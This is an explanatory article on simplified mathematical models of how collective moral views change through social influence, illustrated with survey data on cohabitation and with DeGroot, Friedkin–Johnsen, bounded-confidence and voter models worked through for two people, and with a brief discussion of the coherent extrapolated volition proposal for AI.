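# Simplified models of how collective moral views change through social interaction

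## What is a model of collective moral change, and what is it for?

Collective moral change is a shift in whether the members of a society judge some act or policy to be right, wrong or permissible. People form these judgements partly through contact with one another, and since the 1950s researchers in psychology, sociology, physics and computer science have built mathematical and computer models of that process. The modeller writes a few rules for how one person's view responds to other people's, applies them to a whole population and calculates how opinion changes. The rules omit most of what is true of real people, because a model that included everything would be as hard to understand as the society itself.

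Living together without marrying, for example, caused scandal in Sweden when the practice began, mainly in Stockholm, in the mid-1800s, but it has long been the norm there (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025, *Global directions of change in moral norms*). British opinion changed later. In the long-running British Social Attitudes survey, 64% of people thought such an arrangement all right in 1994, and 81% thought so in 2022 (Clery, 2023, *A liberalisation in attitudes?*).

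Over the same years in Britain, religious affiliation fell, far more people took degrees, and the number of unmarried couples living together in England and Wales more than doubled. In nineteenth-century Stockholm, the practice may have spread because weddings had become more expensive. Researchers use a model of social influence, which leaves out most of these factors, to study how much of the moral change could come from people affecting one another.

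Researchers often measure such movement in log odds instead of percentage points. The odds of a view are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who do not, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Zero means an even split. British acceptance was 64% in 1994, which gives odds of 64 to 36, or about 1.78, and log odds of 0.58. By 2022 acceptance was 81% and the log odds were 1.45. Log odds are useful because a percentage has less room to rise as it nears 100. Another increase of the same size in log odds would raise acceptance only from 81% to about 91%. Across 34 countries, Strimling and colleagues estimate that acceptance of unmarried cohabitation rose by 0.14 to 0.18 in log odds per decade, depending on which data they included. This means the odds were multiplied by about 1.15 to 1.2 each decade.

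### What the modeller has to decide

Anyone who builds a model of this kind, simple or elaborate, must decide how to represent an opinion, how people influence one another, and who interacts with whom. This list comes from Smaldino's introductory lecture course, *Models of Social Dynamics*.

A moral view usually enters a model as a yes or no, or as a number, such as one between 0 for "always wrong" and 1 for "never wrong". Real answers fit these forms badly. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2019) found that 69% of adults thought cohabitation acceptable even for a couple with no plans to marry, 16% thought it acceptable only if the couple planned to marry, and 14% thought it never acceptable. A modeller who needs a yes or no has to count the 16% one way or the other, so American acceptance is either 69% or 85%. The British figures depend on a similar decision. In the log odds above,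 people who answered "neither agree nor disagree" count as not accepting cohabitation. Leaving them out raises the change between 1994 and 2022 from 0.87 to about 1.10, a quarter larger, from the same survey answers. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) also point out in their review of the field, *Opinion dynamics*, that the view a person expresses may differ from the one they privately hold, so some models give each person both an expressed view and a private one.

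Researchers call a simulated person an agent, and a computer model that tracks each agent separately an agent-based model. When one agent meets another, it might move partway toward the other's view, ignore that view because it is too different from its own, or move away from it. Many models give each such relation an influence weight, which is a number for how much one agent's view counts when another updates its own. The weights can differ by direction, so a teenager might give a parent's view a weight of 0.3 while the parent gives the teenager's view 0.05. An agent who gives everyone else a weight of zero never changes its view.

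The easiest assumption about who meets whom is that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Other modellers place agents on a grid, where each deals only with its neighbours, or link them in a network reconstructed from real contacts, such as those on social media. The links may also change as people drop acquaintances they disagree with. This choice could matter a good deal in Britain, where Clery's figures for 2022 show 93% of people without a religion accepting cohabitation, against 35% of those who belong to a non-Christian faith. If people mostly talk to others of their own background, someone in the second group may seldom hear the national majority's view, and a model in which everyone mixes freely will exaggerate the pressure on that person to conform.

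### Where opinion can end up

Once the rules are set, the modeller runs the model and looks at where the population's views settle. Consensus means that everyone holds the same view, or nearly the same. Lasting disagreement, which physicists call fragmentation, means that the population settles into groups whose members agree with each other but differ from the other groups. Polarization is harder to define. Most researchers accept that it is highest when two camps of equal size are at opposite ends of the scale, and lowest under consensus. A common measure is the standard deviation of opinion, scaled so that consensus scores 0 and the two opposed camps score 1. On this measure, opinions spread evenly along a scale with many steps score about 0.58.

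Between the extremes, it is less clear how to apply these terms. Starnini and colleagues compare a population in which 85% say no and 15% say yes with one in which 80% are neutral and the rest are split equally between yes and no. The first has a large majority on one side, but views in the second are closer together on average. Which population is nearer to consensus depends on what one wants to use the term for.

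How the modeller represents opinions also affects whether a model appears to show polarization. If agents can hold only a yes or a no, an even split automatically counts as maximal polarization, whether the people they represent are furious or barely interested. Readers therefore need to know the opinion scale and the measure of polarization to interpret a report that a model "produces polarization".

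### Bringing in moral content

The equations described so far could also model opinions about films or political parties. One way to make a model specifically moral is to give the agents different kinds of arguments. Several researchers have done this using moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that people's moral arguments can be reduced to a few basic concerns.

Strimling and colleagues work with six grounds for moral arguments: harm, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and purity. For example, "we should not be cruel" appeals to harm, and "we should not betray our group" appeals to loyalty. They call arguments from harm, fairness or liberty "individualizing" because these concern what happens to individual people. They call arguments from loyalty, authority or purity "binding" because these concern a community's structure and ideals. Someone who defends cohabitation by saying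 that adults should be free to live as they like is using an individualizing argument. An opponent who replies that couples should respect society's traditions, or live in a way God would approve of, is using binding arguments.

Researchers dispute the list of foundations, which differs between versions of the theory. Strimling and colleagues use six foundations to classify arguments, but the questionnaires they use to compare countries provide scores for only five, omitting liberty. Classifying the arguments also does not prove that they influence anyone's views. A person may object to cohabitation out of distaste and cite tradition only when asked to explain. The two kinds of argument are best treated as provisional categories that models can test.

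### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A model of collective moral change might help explain why British acceptance of cohabitation rose, predict its level in 2040, or estimate what British people would think of cohabitation if they knew its effects on couples and children and had debated it thoroughly. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another.

Explaining past change means finding the process that produced it. Clery followed people born in the same decade from survey to survey and found that each generation's views on marriage and family stayed roughly where they were. National opinion on cohabitation therefore shifted mainly through cohort replacement, as older and stricter generations died and more permissive ones took their place, rather than through adults persuading one another or getting used to the idea as their neighbours did it. Acceptance of same-sex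 relationships also rose, from 17% calling them "not wrong at all" in 1983 to 67% in 2022, but there every generation grew markedly more accepting from the 1990s onward. A model in which adults persuade one another could be fitted to both trends, but it would be largely wrong about cohabitation. Social influence could still have shaped views on cohabitation, because Clery suggests that young people may take their attitudes from the families and peers around them as they come of age. In that case, the influence happens early and then mostly stops.

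A forecaster has less need to understand causes, because extending trends is enough if they persist, and to some degree they do. Strimling and colleagues split their international survey records into an earlier and a later period and compared the changes on 25 moral issues. The correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the pattern of change was exactly the same in both periods. But trends can also reverse. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of British people who described themselves as not at all prejudiced against transgender people fell from 82% to 64%, and the share who thought a person should be able to change the sex on their birth certificate fell from 53% to 30%. A forecaster in 2019 who looked only at the previous four decades, when answers on sex and family had become increasingly permissive, would have had little reason to expect these declines.

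Nobody can survey the values people would hold after reflection, because the conditions that define them, such as fuller knowledge and better reasoning, have not come about and may never do so. A very long forecast is not a substitute. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia article about one proposal for using such values, gives the example of asking an advanced AI what civilizations will think in a thousand years. By then people might have damaged their judgement while trying to modify their brains, and a correct prediction would reflect that damage.

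This last aim arose from a question about AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes humanity would share if people knew more, reasoned better and had developed further together, a proposal known as CEV. He argued that the extrapolation must include human interaction, because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently, and because social life helps make people kinder. But following every person through every encounter is infeasible. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, which makes about 3.4 × 10^19 pairs of people, each with two influence weights, one in each direction. Yudkowsky did envisage modelling each mind, but only in as much detail as the question needed, and he held that no amount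 of computing power would allow a perfect simulation. He hoped that a population might be easier to predict than a person. An approximate extrapolation could perhaps establish, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, without establishing whether any particular person would agree.

### Change and improvement

A model may show that nearly everyone will come to accept a practice, but the practice may still be wrong. Concluding that it is right requires a further premise about what makes moral beliefs of this kind correct, and equations for the spread of opinion don't supply one. For example, British views on cohabitation and on transgender people's legal recognition moved in opposite directions. The same equations could describe both changes, so they can't settle a disagreement about which was an improvement. The plus and minus signs in the data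 don't indicate which opinions are better either, because Strimling and colleagues chose arbitrarily, for each issue, which of the two opposed opinions to count as positive.

Arbital states the general point: "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement." An estimate of reflective values is therefore meant to count only certain changes, such as those that come from learning a fact or hearing a new argument, and to leave out others, such as giving in to ridicule. Someone has to decide which changes count, and that takes judgement about what good reasoning is.

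A separate dispute is how much authority the result would have. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that CEV would have none, and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions if they differed from its output. The Arbital article identifies what is right, as a given speaker means the word, with what that speaker would want under ideal reflection. On that view, a good estimate of someone's reflective values would be evidence about what is right in that person's sense of the word. But the view is a claim in moral philosophy, and a model would not support it even if it predicted survey results perfectly.

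## How far do people's moral views depend on other people?

A model of social influence can explain changes in moral opinion only if people's moral views respond to other people's. Experiments show that they do, at least for a few minutes. Repeated surveys of the same adults over several years find much less lasting change, and a good model has to be consistent with both results.

### Answering in front of a group

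Many experiments on moral conformity copy a design that the psychologist Solomon Asch used in the 1950s. Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several actors had given a plainly wrong answer, and in about a third of trials people gave the wrong answer too. In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023) used moral dilemmas instead of lines and ran the experiment over video calls. They randomly assigned 120 adults to answer alone or to answer aloud after four actors who posed as fellow participants. On eight of the dilemmas, all four actors gave the answer that most people in earlier research had rejected.

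One dilemma asks whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Nobody who answered alone accepted this, but 15% of those who had just heard four actors accept it agreed with them. Another asks whether someone may break the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb that would kill thousands. Of the people who answered alone, 78% accepted this, compared with 62% of those who had just heard the actors reject it. Answers shifted toward the actors on all eight dilemmas, by 8 to 18 percentage points, but the shift was statistically significant on only four. Together, the figures imply that about one in six of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with the actors went along with them, roughly half the rate Asch found when people judged the lengths of lines.

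That is a sizeable effect for four strangers who gave no reasons. But the researchers recorded only what people said aloud, and only once. Some participants may have decided that the actors were right, while others may have privately disagreed but gone along to avoid an awkward moment.

Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, tested whether people change their private moral judgements when others disagree. At home, 103 students from a Polish university read 20 short descriptions of mild misconduct, such as a woman spanking her child over bad grades, and said whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later they repeated the task in a laboratory, answering after three actors who always contradicted the student's earlier answer. The students reversed 43% of their judgements. In a second study, 138 students in Britain did the same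 in virtual reality. They reversed 30% of their judgements when they believed people controlled the other figures in the room and 26% when they believed AI did, a difference that could be due to chance.

Neither study had a comparison group that answered twice without pressure, and people often change such answers anyway. Bocian and colleagues cite earlier research in which moral judgements made about a week apart had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. If that held here, and "good" and "bad" answers were about equally common, students would have reversed 15% to 20% of their judgements without the actors. The actors would then account for a little over half of the 43%. Their share could be smaller, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases.

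People may conform less on some moral questions than on others. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists two experiments on this from 2013. Kundu and Cummins found a strong effect on moral dilemmas, but tested only 33 students. Lisciandra and colleagues tested 97 students and found less conformity on moral norms than on norms of decency and social convention. In the Polish laboratory, students reversed 32% of their judgements about people who had harmed someone, compared with 46% to 52% for unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity. In virtual reality, most of these differences disappeared.

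Researchers also dispute whether people conform more readily to some moral views than to others. In the dilemmas that psychologists use most, someone can save several people by sacrificing one. The utilitarian answer is to accept the sacrifice for the sake of the total benefit, and the deontological answer is to refuse it because of a rule, such as the one against killing. Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, found that people conformed to deontological majorities but not to utilitarian ones, and suggested that people were adjusting their answers strategically. However, Hennig and Rebholz point out in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* that the study measured judgements only after people had seen the majority's answer. They plan a retest that measures judgements both before and after.

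The video-call experiment seems to contradict Bostyn and Roets, because three of its four significant shifts occurred under pressure the researchers class as utilitarian. But some of the labels are doubtful. In one dilemma, a surgeon's colleague plans to let a comatose patient die and use his organs for five accident victims. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues treat "it is not acceptable to stop him" as the deontological answer, even though it lets the colleague go ahead. For now there is no firm basis for building a bias toward either kind of answer into a model.

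It is also unclear how much the presence of other people matters. Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory tested 363 people online and found that they tended to shift their ratings of moral decisions toward other people's (*The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*). Lisciandra and colleagues, by contrast, found conformity when students answered aloud in a group but not when they read the others' answers on a screen.

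### Talking it over

Participants in these experiments could not ask the actors for reasons or argue back. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied real discussions among audience members at two public events, 3,288 in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. Everyone first rated how acceptable certain actions were, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. One scenario involved an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and in another, parents smother a crying baby so that soldiers will not find the rest of the family. Depending on the scenario, between 34% and 56% of people chose 0 or 10. Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a number, or to write an X if they could not.

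Groups with widely separated views agreed less often. But a group of three was more likely to agree when its middle member stood about halfway between the other two than when two members held similar views and could outnumber the third. Agreement was also more common when the middle member was confident and the member most opposed to the action was unsure. The middle member's first rating had the greatest weight in the group's final number. Navajas and colleagues found that neither a simple average of the members' ratings nor an average weighted by confidence would give the middle member as much weight as they observed.

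In Buenos Aires, people also gave a second private rating after the discussion, which the researchers used to see whether the two members who had disagreed most affected each other. In groups that had agreed, the opponent's initial rating had a weight of 0.33 in predicting a person's later private rating. In groups that had failed to agree, the weight was 0.01, no different from the weight among people who had never spoken. So some people changed their private views as well as giving way in public. Reaching agreement may not have caused the whole difference, though, because people who are ready to change their minds are also more likely to reach agreement.

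Discussion made groups more extreme about as often as it made them more moderate. A group's average view became less extreme in 42.5% of debates and more extreme in 41.1%, although the shifts toward moderation were larger. The middle member's influence helps explain both outcomes. For example, three people with ratings of 0, 9 and 10 have an average of 6.3, but if they settle near the middle member's 9, the group becomes more extreme.

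Groups may also reason differently from individuals about sacrificing one person to save others. Keshmirian and her collaborators had groups of four or five people judge dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. The joint judgements were more utilitarian than the private ones made before or after, so much of the shift disappeared after the discussion. The researchers thought that sharing a decision might make breaking a moral rule less distressing. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* reports a later experiment that separates three possible causes: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral rules, and being less reluctant to act. Groups differed from individuals only in giving more weight to consequences. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI language models also become more utilitarian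 when they discuss dilemmas in groups, but apparently for other reasons.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which gives people a whole weekend to consider the issues. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then meet in moderated small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. In 2019 more than 500 American voters took part in one near Dallas called America in One Room. Among the Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%.

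This shift is much larger than any in the conformity experiments, and it concerned a real policy. But a deliberative poll combines new facts, expert answers and long conversations with strangers, so we can't tell from the result how much of the change came from hearing other participants' moral views. A model in which agents respond only to one another's opinions would leave out the briefing papers and the experts.

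### Arguments from the other side

Some models assume that people who meet a view very different from their own move further away from it. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) reports a test of this assumption on people recruited through Facebook. The researchers measured participants' opinions before and after showing them arguments that differed in political position and in the moral concerns they appealed to. Opinions generally moved toward the arguments, and they moved further when the participant saw the source as ideologically similar. The evidence that anyone moved away was weak and limited to very large disagreements. However, each participant read isolated arguments, and a quarrel with a neighbour could have a different effect.

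Similarity also mattered in a study of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Kumar and Xiao, in *Understanding Morality behind Human opinion and reasoning*, analysed about 4,600 posts and 110,000 comments, using a dictionary that links words to moral foundations. Comments that earned a delta used moral language closer to the original post's than other comments did. People whose posts used stronger moral language tended to award deltas later in the discussion. The posters had asked to be challenged, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people. The study also had no random assignment, so the similarity may simply reflect that persuasive writers are good at echoing the words of the person they are answering.

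### How much of the change lasts?

Nearly all these experiments end within an hour or a few weeks. To find out whether adults change their moral views permanently, researchers use panel surveys, which interview the same people several times over a period of years. But people often give different answers on different days without having changed their minds. They misread a question, have just seen a news story or have never thought much about the subject.

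Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey proposed a way to separate such wavering from lasting change in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). The method needs at least three interviews with the same person. Suppose Anna says in 2006 that sex before marriage is wrong, and in 2008 that it is not. Ben gives the same two answers in the opposite order. If both have settled views and merely waver, they are equally likely to say "not wrong" in 2010. If both have changed their minds, Anna is more likely than Ben to say "not wrong".

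Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer from the first two. If both earlier answers predict it equally well, that suggests people have settled views with temporary fluctuations. If the more recent answer predicts it better, at least some people have changed their views lastingly. They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels from 2006 to 2014. The results were mixed but fitted settled views better than continual updating, and most of the change they saw was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about high-profile issues and behaviour that others can see. Among moral issues, people did change their minds about gay rights, including same-sex marriage.

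This matches Clery's British findings on same-sex relationships and marriage, and earlier work by Vaisey and Omar Lizardo, who found that cohort replacement explained changes in American attitudes better than shifts affecting all ages together.

An important limit of Kiley and Vaisey's panels is that each person gave three interviews over about four years. Someone who permanently changes their mind once in twenty years has only about a one in five chance of doing so in that time. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023), Philipp Lersch replied with much longer panels from several countries. He argued that early experience has a strong, lasting effect but that adults continue to change. The two positions are closer than they may seem, since slow drift over decades can look like stability over four years.

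Stable answers also do not prove that other people have no influence. A woman may give the same answer about abortion for thirty years partly because her family, friends and church all disapprove of it. If she moved away and lost touch with them, her view might change. A panel survey cannot show whether her view depends on the people around her unless it includes questions about them.

Recent work has not resolved how far people's moral views depend on others. Panel studies have found everyday moral judgements to be stable, and *How Implicit Upward Social Comparison Changes Third-Party Moral Judgement*, presented in August 2026, examines when they do shift. Undergraduates judged ambiguous situations, learned a fellow student's judgements and answered again about a month later. Those who had disagreed more with the other student changed more, while the other student's popularity made no clear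 difference. But only 35 people completed the study, and chance could produce the same pattern, because a student whose first answer happened to be unusually extreme will tend both to disagree with others and to give a less extreme answer next time.

### Splitting a ten-point rise

Arithmetic can separate the effect of generational turnover from the effect of people changing their minds. In a hypothetical society of 1,000 adults, support for some practice rises from 50% to 60% over fifteen years, during which 200 older adults die and 200 young people reach adulthood.

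| | Supporters at the start | Supporters at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults present throughout | 440 (55%) | 460 (57.5%) | +20 |
| 200 who die, and the 200 who replace them | 60 (30%) | 140 (70%) | +80 |
| All 1,000 adults | 500 (50%) | 600 (60%) | +100 |

Changed minds contribute two of the ten percentage points, and turnover contributes eight. If support among the 800 had instead risen from 440 to 520, with 80 supporters among the newcomers, national opinion would still have risen by ten points, but eight of them would have come from changed minds. Two polls that reported only national totals would show the same results in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers need at least the answers broken down by birth year.

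Even the figure of 20 is a net result. Perhaps 20 people came to support the practice and nobody abandoned it, or perhaps 120 came to support it and 100 abandoned it. In the second case, a model would have far more persuasion to explain. A panel survey can help distinguish these cases because it follows individuals, provided that researchers first separate lasting changes from wavering.

### What a model needs

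The experiments justify including some influence between agents and suggest that its strength should vary. People move further toward sources they see as similar to themselves, and a confident person in the middle can affect a discussion more than simple averaging would predict. A model that gives everybody the same influence weight would capture neither pattern.

Agents also need to be stubborn, which a model can represent by giving each one a settled view that pulls its answers back after a temporary shift. An agent might then go along with four strangers on a video call and return to its old view the next day. The pull should be weaker in young agents, and perhaps on issues under intense public debate. Without this pull, small shifts like those in the laboratory would add up from one meeting to the next, and adults would change their views much faster than panel surveys suggest.

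Finally, young agents have to replace old ones as they die, and the modeller must decide where the young agents get their views. If they copied their parents, the turnover would change very little. In the imaginary society, 70% of the newcomers support the practice, compared with 30% of the people they replace, so something besides their parents, such as friends, schools or the media, must have shaped their views.

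## What happens if people simply move toward one another's moral views?

In the oldest models of social influence, people revise their views by averaging them with the views of those around them. If they keep doing this, nearly any population eventually agrees completely. Real societies disagree about moral questions for generations, so modellers have tried other rules, in which people hold on to part of their original view, ignore anyone whose view is too far from their own, or copy one person at a time.

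An example with two people is enough to compare the rules. Suppose Mira and Tom each rate living together without marrying on a scale from 0 ("always wrong") to 1 ("never wrong"). Mira starts at 0.9 and Tom at 0.3. Mira gives Tom's view an influence weight of 0.2 and her own 0.8. Tom gives Mira's view a weight of 0.4 and his own 0.6.

### Repeated averaging

After one conversation, Mira's view is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and Tom's is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. In the next round, they average their new views using the same weights and reach 0.73 and 0.64. The general formula is x(t+1) = Wx(t), where x(t) lists everyone's views after t rounds and W is the table of weights. Each person has a row in W, and each row adds up to 1. For Mira and Tom, W = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]].

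The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this formula in 1974 as a way for experts to combine their probability estimates. The psychologist John French had used a simpler version in 1956 to study power in groups, as Proskurnikov and Tempo recount in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017). In French's version, people give equal weight to everyone they hear, themselves included.

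Mira and Tom end at 0.7. In each round Tom covers 0.4 of the gap between them and Mira covers 0.2, so he moves twice as far as she does, and they meet two thirds of the way from his starting point to hers. Mira's first view therefore has a weight of two thirds in the final one, and Proskurnikov and Tempo call this weight her social power. Where they meet depends only on the ratio of the weights they give each other. If Mira gave Tom a weight of 0.01 and Tom gave Mira 0.02, they would still finish at 0.7, but would need 135 rounds instead of 5 to come within 0.01 of each other.

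Larger populations behave the same way. As long as everyone gives their own view some weight, consensus follows whenever at least one person's view can reach all the others, directly or through a chain of acquaintances. In theory, a few friendships between religious and non-religious people in Britain would eventually bring the whole country to one view of cohabitation. If Tom gave Mira no weight, she would slowly come down to his 0.3. The main exception to consensus is when two people who listen to nobody else disagree. Neither would move, and everyone who listened to both would end up somewhere between them.

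In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson asked why disagreement persists if influence works like this. Part of the answer may be that DeGroot's formula gives distant opinions too much influence, since the further away another person's view is, the more it shifts one's own. *Convergence and consensus analysis of a class of best-response opinion dynamics* (2025) cites earlier work that identifies this feature as the reason the model reaches consensus so easily.

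People would follow DeGroot's rule if their discomfort from disagreement grew with the square of the gap between views. If it grew only in proportion to the gap, Mira and Tom would both keep their views, because each puts more than half the weight on their own. Under the same assumption, three people who weighted one another equally would all adopt the middle view. This is closer to what Navajas and colleagues found in discussions in Buenos Aires and Vancouver, where the middle member had more influence than averaging predicts.

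### Keeping part of a first view

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model in which people's first views continue to influence them. Each person's new view is s × (the weighted average of current views) + (1 − s) × (that person's first view), where s is the person's susceptibility to influence. When s is 1, the formula reduces to DeGroot's, and when s is 0, the person never moves. If s is 0.5 for both Mira and Tom, they stop well short of agreement.

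| Round | Mira, DeGroot | Tom, DeGroot | Mira, Friedkin–Johnsen | Tom, Friedkin–Johnsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| In the long run | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.45 |

Mira's view stops changing at 0.825 and Tom's at 0.45. At that point, the average of their current views, using Mira's weights, is 0.75. Halfway between that and her first view of 0.9 is 0.825, so her view stays there. The same calculation for Tom gives 0.45. More than half of the original disagreement remains. Even if both kept only a tenth of their weight on their first views, they would still differ by about 0.09.

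Unequal attachment has a more drastic effect. If Tom keeps half his weight on his first view and Mira keeps none on hers, both end at 0.3, where Tom started. Each round, Tom moves back a little toward his first view and Mira follows him. In this model, one moderately stubborn person among fully open-minded people eventually brings everyone else to that person's first view, whatever its merits.

Modellers often treat a person's first view as a private conviction and the changing view as what the person expresses, as in *Countering Election Sway* (2025). Interpreted this way, the model suits the conformity experiments and includes the pull back toward a settled view that panel surveys suggest.

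### Listening only to people nearby

In bounded-confidence models, people are influenced by a view only if it is within a distance d of their own. In the model by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and their colleagues, agents meet in random pairs. If their views x₁ and x₂ are closer than d, each agent moves a fraction μ of the way toward the other, up to half, so that x₁ becomes x₁ + μ(x₂ − x₁). In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's model, everyone updates at once, each taking the plain average of their own view and all others within d of it.

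Mira and Tom are 0.6 apart. If d is 0.5, they ignore each other and stay at 0.9 and 0.3 permanently. If d is 0.7, they meet at 0.6, because these rules weight both people equally and leave out Mira's greater influence.

With a third person, the choice between the two versions can determine whether the group reaches consensus or splits permanently, because in one they all talk together and in the other they talk in pairs. Suppose Priya starts at 0.6 and d is 0.4, so that she is within range of both Mira and Tom, but they are out of range of each other. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule, Mira moves to 0.75 and Tom to 0.45, while Priya stays at 0.6. All three are now within range of one another, and in the next round they agree on 0.6. Under Deffuant's rule with μ at one half, if Priya meets Tom first, they both move to 0.45, which leaves Mira permanently out of range. If Priya meets Mira first,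 Tom is left out instead.

*Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) illustrates that, in a large population, high thresholds lead to consensus and low ones to fragmentation. Each group draws in people whose views are within roughly the threshold, d, on either side, so views spread evenly over the scale end up in about 1/(2d) large groups, which means one if d is 0.5 and about five if it is 0.1. In results from Deffuant and colleagues that Smaldino reproduces, a person's starting view only roughly predicts their final one.

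### Copying one person

In the voter model, which mathematicians introduced in the 1970s, a person adopts the view of someone chosen at random from their acquaintances. The views are usually just yes or no, but Mira and Tom can copy each other's numbers. Suppose we pick one of them at random each round. If we pick Mira, she copies Tom with probability 0.2, and if we pick Tom, he copies Mira with probability 0.4. Once either copies the other, they agree and their views stop changing. Tom is twice as likely to be the one who copies, so they end at 0.9 with probability two thirds and at 0.3 with probability one third. No single run ends at 0.7, but the average over many runs is 0.7, the same as DeGroot's answer.

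In a population where everyone is equally likely to copy everyone else, the chance that everyone ends up accepting a practice equals the share who accepted it at the start. If 64% of people initially accept cohabitation, there is a 36% chance that everyone will end up rejecting it. An evenly divided town of 10,000 people who each copied someone once a week would take about 130 years on average to become unanimous. This time grows in proportion to the population, so the model's long-run result has little bearing on what could happen in a whole country.

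In other versions, a person needs more than one example before switching. If people wait until enough others have changed, views can shift suddenly, as "Why do moral norms sometimes change suddenly?" explains.

### The starting range

None of these rules can produce a view outside the range of a population's starting views. A weighted average without negative weights is never larger than the largest number in it or smaller than the smallest, so from one round to the next the most permissive view never rises and the strictest never falls. If Mira and Tom start at 0.9 and 0.3, neither can ever reach 0.95 or 0.2. Holding on to first views doesn't change this, since those views are also within the range, and a person who copies can only take a view that someone already has.

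New moral positions do appear, however. If everyone in a society rated slavery between 0.4 and 1, no amount of averaging would produce an abolitionist. The models could describe only how her view spread after she had formed it in some other way.

Averaging does not easily explain even how a minority view spreads. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the people who called same-sex relationships "not wrong at all" grew from a small minority into a majority. They were at the end of the scale, and averaging pulls people at the ends inward. Under averaging, most of the country could move to their position only if they held nearly all the social power. The survey's broad answer categories may explain some of the discrepancy, because a person who moved from 0.7 to 0.95 would probably also choose "not wrong at all". The voter model lets people jump to the end of the scale, but when everyone is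 equally influential, a minority is as likely to lose supporters as to gain them.

The scale also limits what these models can represent. Someone who proposes a new legal status for unmarried couples adds an option that may not lie anywhere between "always wrong" and "never wrong". Starnini and colleagues mention a few models in which agents can invent new positions, but most modellers fix the possible positions in advance.

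One way past the limit is to have agents occasionally pick a view at random, which some modellers have described as free will. This lets an abolitionist appear but gives no reason why she should be more likely than someone with the opposite view. Another way is to let agents learn from their own experience. Meylahn and Searle (2024), in *Opinion dynamics beyond social influence*, treat an opinion as a way of interpreting experience. Their example is a friend of the Sheriff of Nottingham who believes that the poor are lazy, and then meets a man whose livelihood the Sheriff unjustly took. Agents track how often experience fits their opinion and abandon the opinion if it fits too rarely, although they tolerate a poorer fit if many neighbours share the opinion. An agent can therefore leave a view that everyone around it holds. But the modeller still has to list the available opinions and decide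 how often experience will support each one, which for a moral question comes close to deciding the answer.

### Is the averaged view a rational one?

DeGroot's formula can also serve as advice. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued that people who disagree ought to average their views repeatedly, and that the result is a rational consensus. They interpret an influence weight as respect for someone's competence. If Tom gives Mira's judgement a weight of 0.4 but refuses to move toward her, he is ignoring evidence he considers good. In their words, "refusing to aggregate is equivalent to assigning everyone else a weight of zero", which Lehrer regarded as dogmatism. After one round Mira and Tom still respect each other and still disagree, so the same reasoning applies in each further round until they agree.

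Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, accept that trusting someone is in tension with disagreeing with them, but they doubt that this procedure is the way to resolve it. Someone who has not already accepted the model may want independent evidence of a mistake before revising their view. Going beyond the first round is also hard to justify. When Tom hears Mira's view for the second time, he learns only that she has moved toward him. She has given him no new information about cohabitation, so if he moves again, he counts her original opinion twice.

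The choice of formula also needs to be justified. With the same views and the same mutual respect, Mira and Tom could use a weighted geometric average, in which they raise each view to the power of its weight and multiply the results. They would then agree on about 0.62 instead of 0.70. Martini and colleagues argue that nothing in the idea of respect favours either formula.

In Lehrer and Wagner's second interpretation, later rounds stand for different kinds of competence: how well people judge the issue, how well they judge who is good at judging it, and so on. This avoids the double counting, but few people could form an opinion about anyone's skill at recognising people who recognise experts. The mathematics would still give those opinions as much force as the ones about the issue itself.

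Perhaps the most damaging objection is that a bishop, an employer or a popular classmate may have a large weight for reasons unrelated to moral insight. French introduced the weights to represent power, and the experimental literature that Starnini and colleagues review treats status as a source of influence alongside ability. Even when people sincerely try to identify the most competent, they do badly. Martini and colleagues cite research on expert judgement in which perceived expertise mostly had no positive correlation with performance. Self-confidence also increases a person's influence. If Tom raised the weight on his own view from 0.6 to 0.9, the consensus would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, even though nobody had learned anything.

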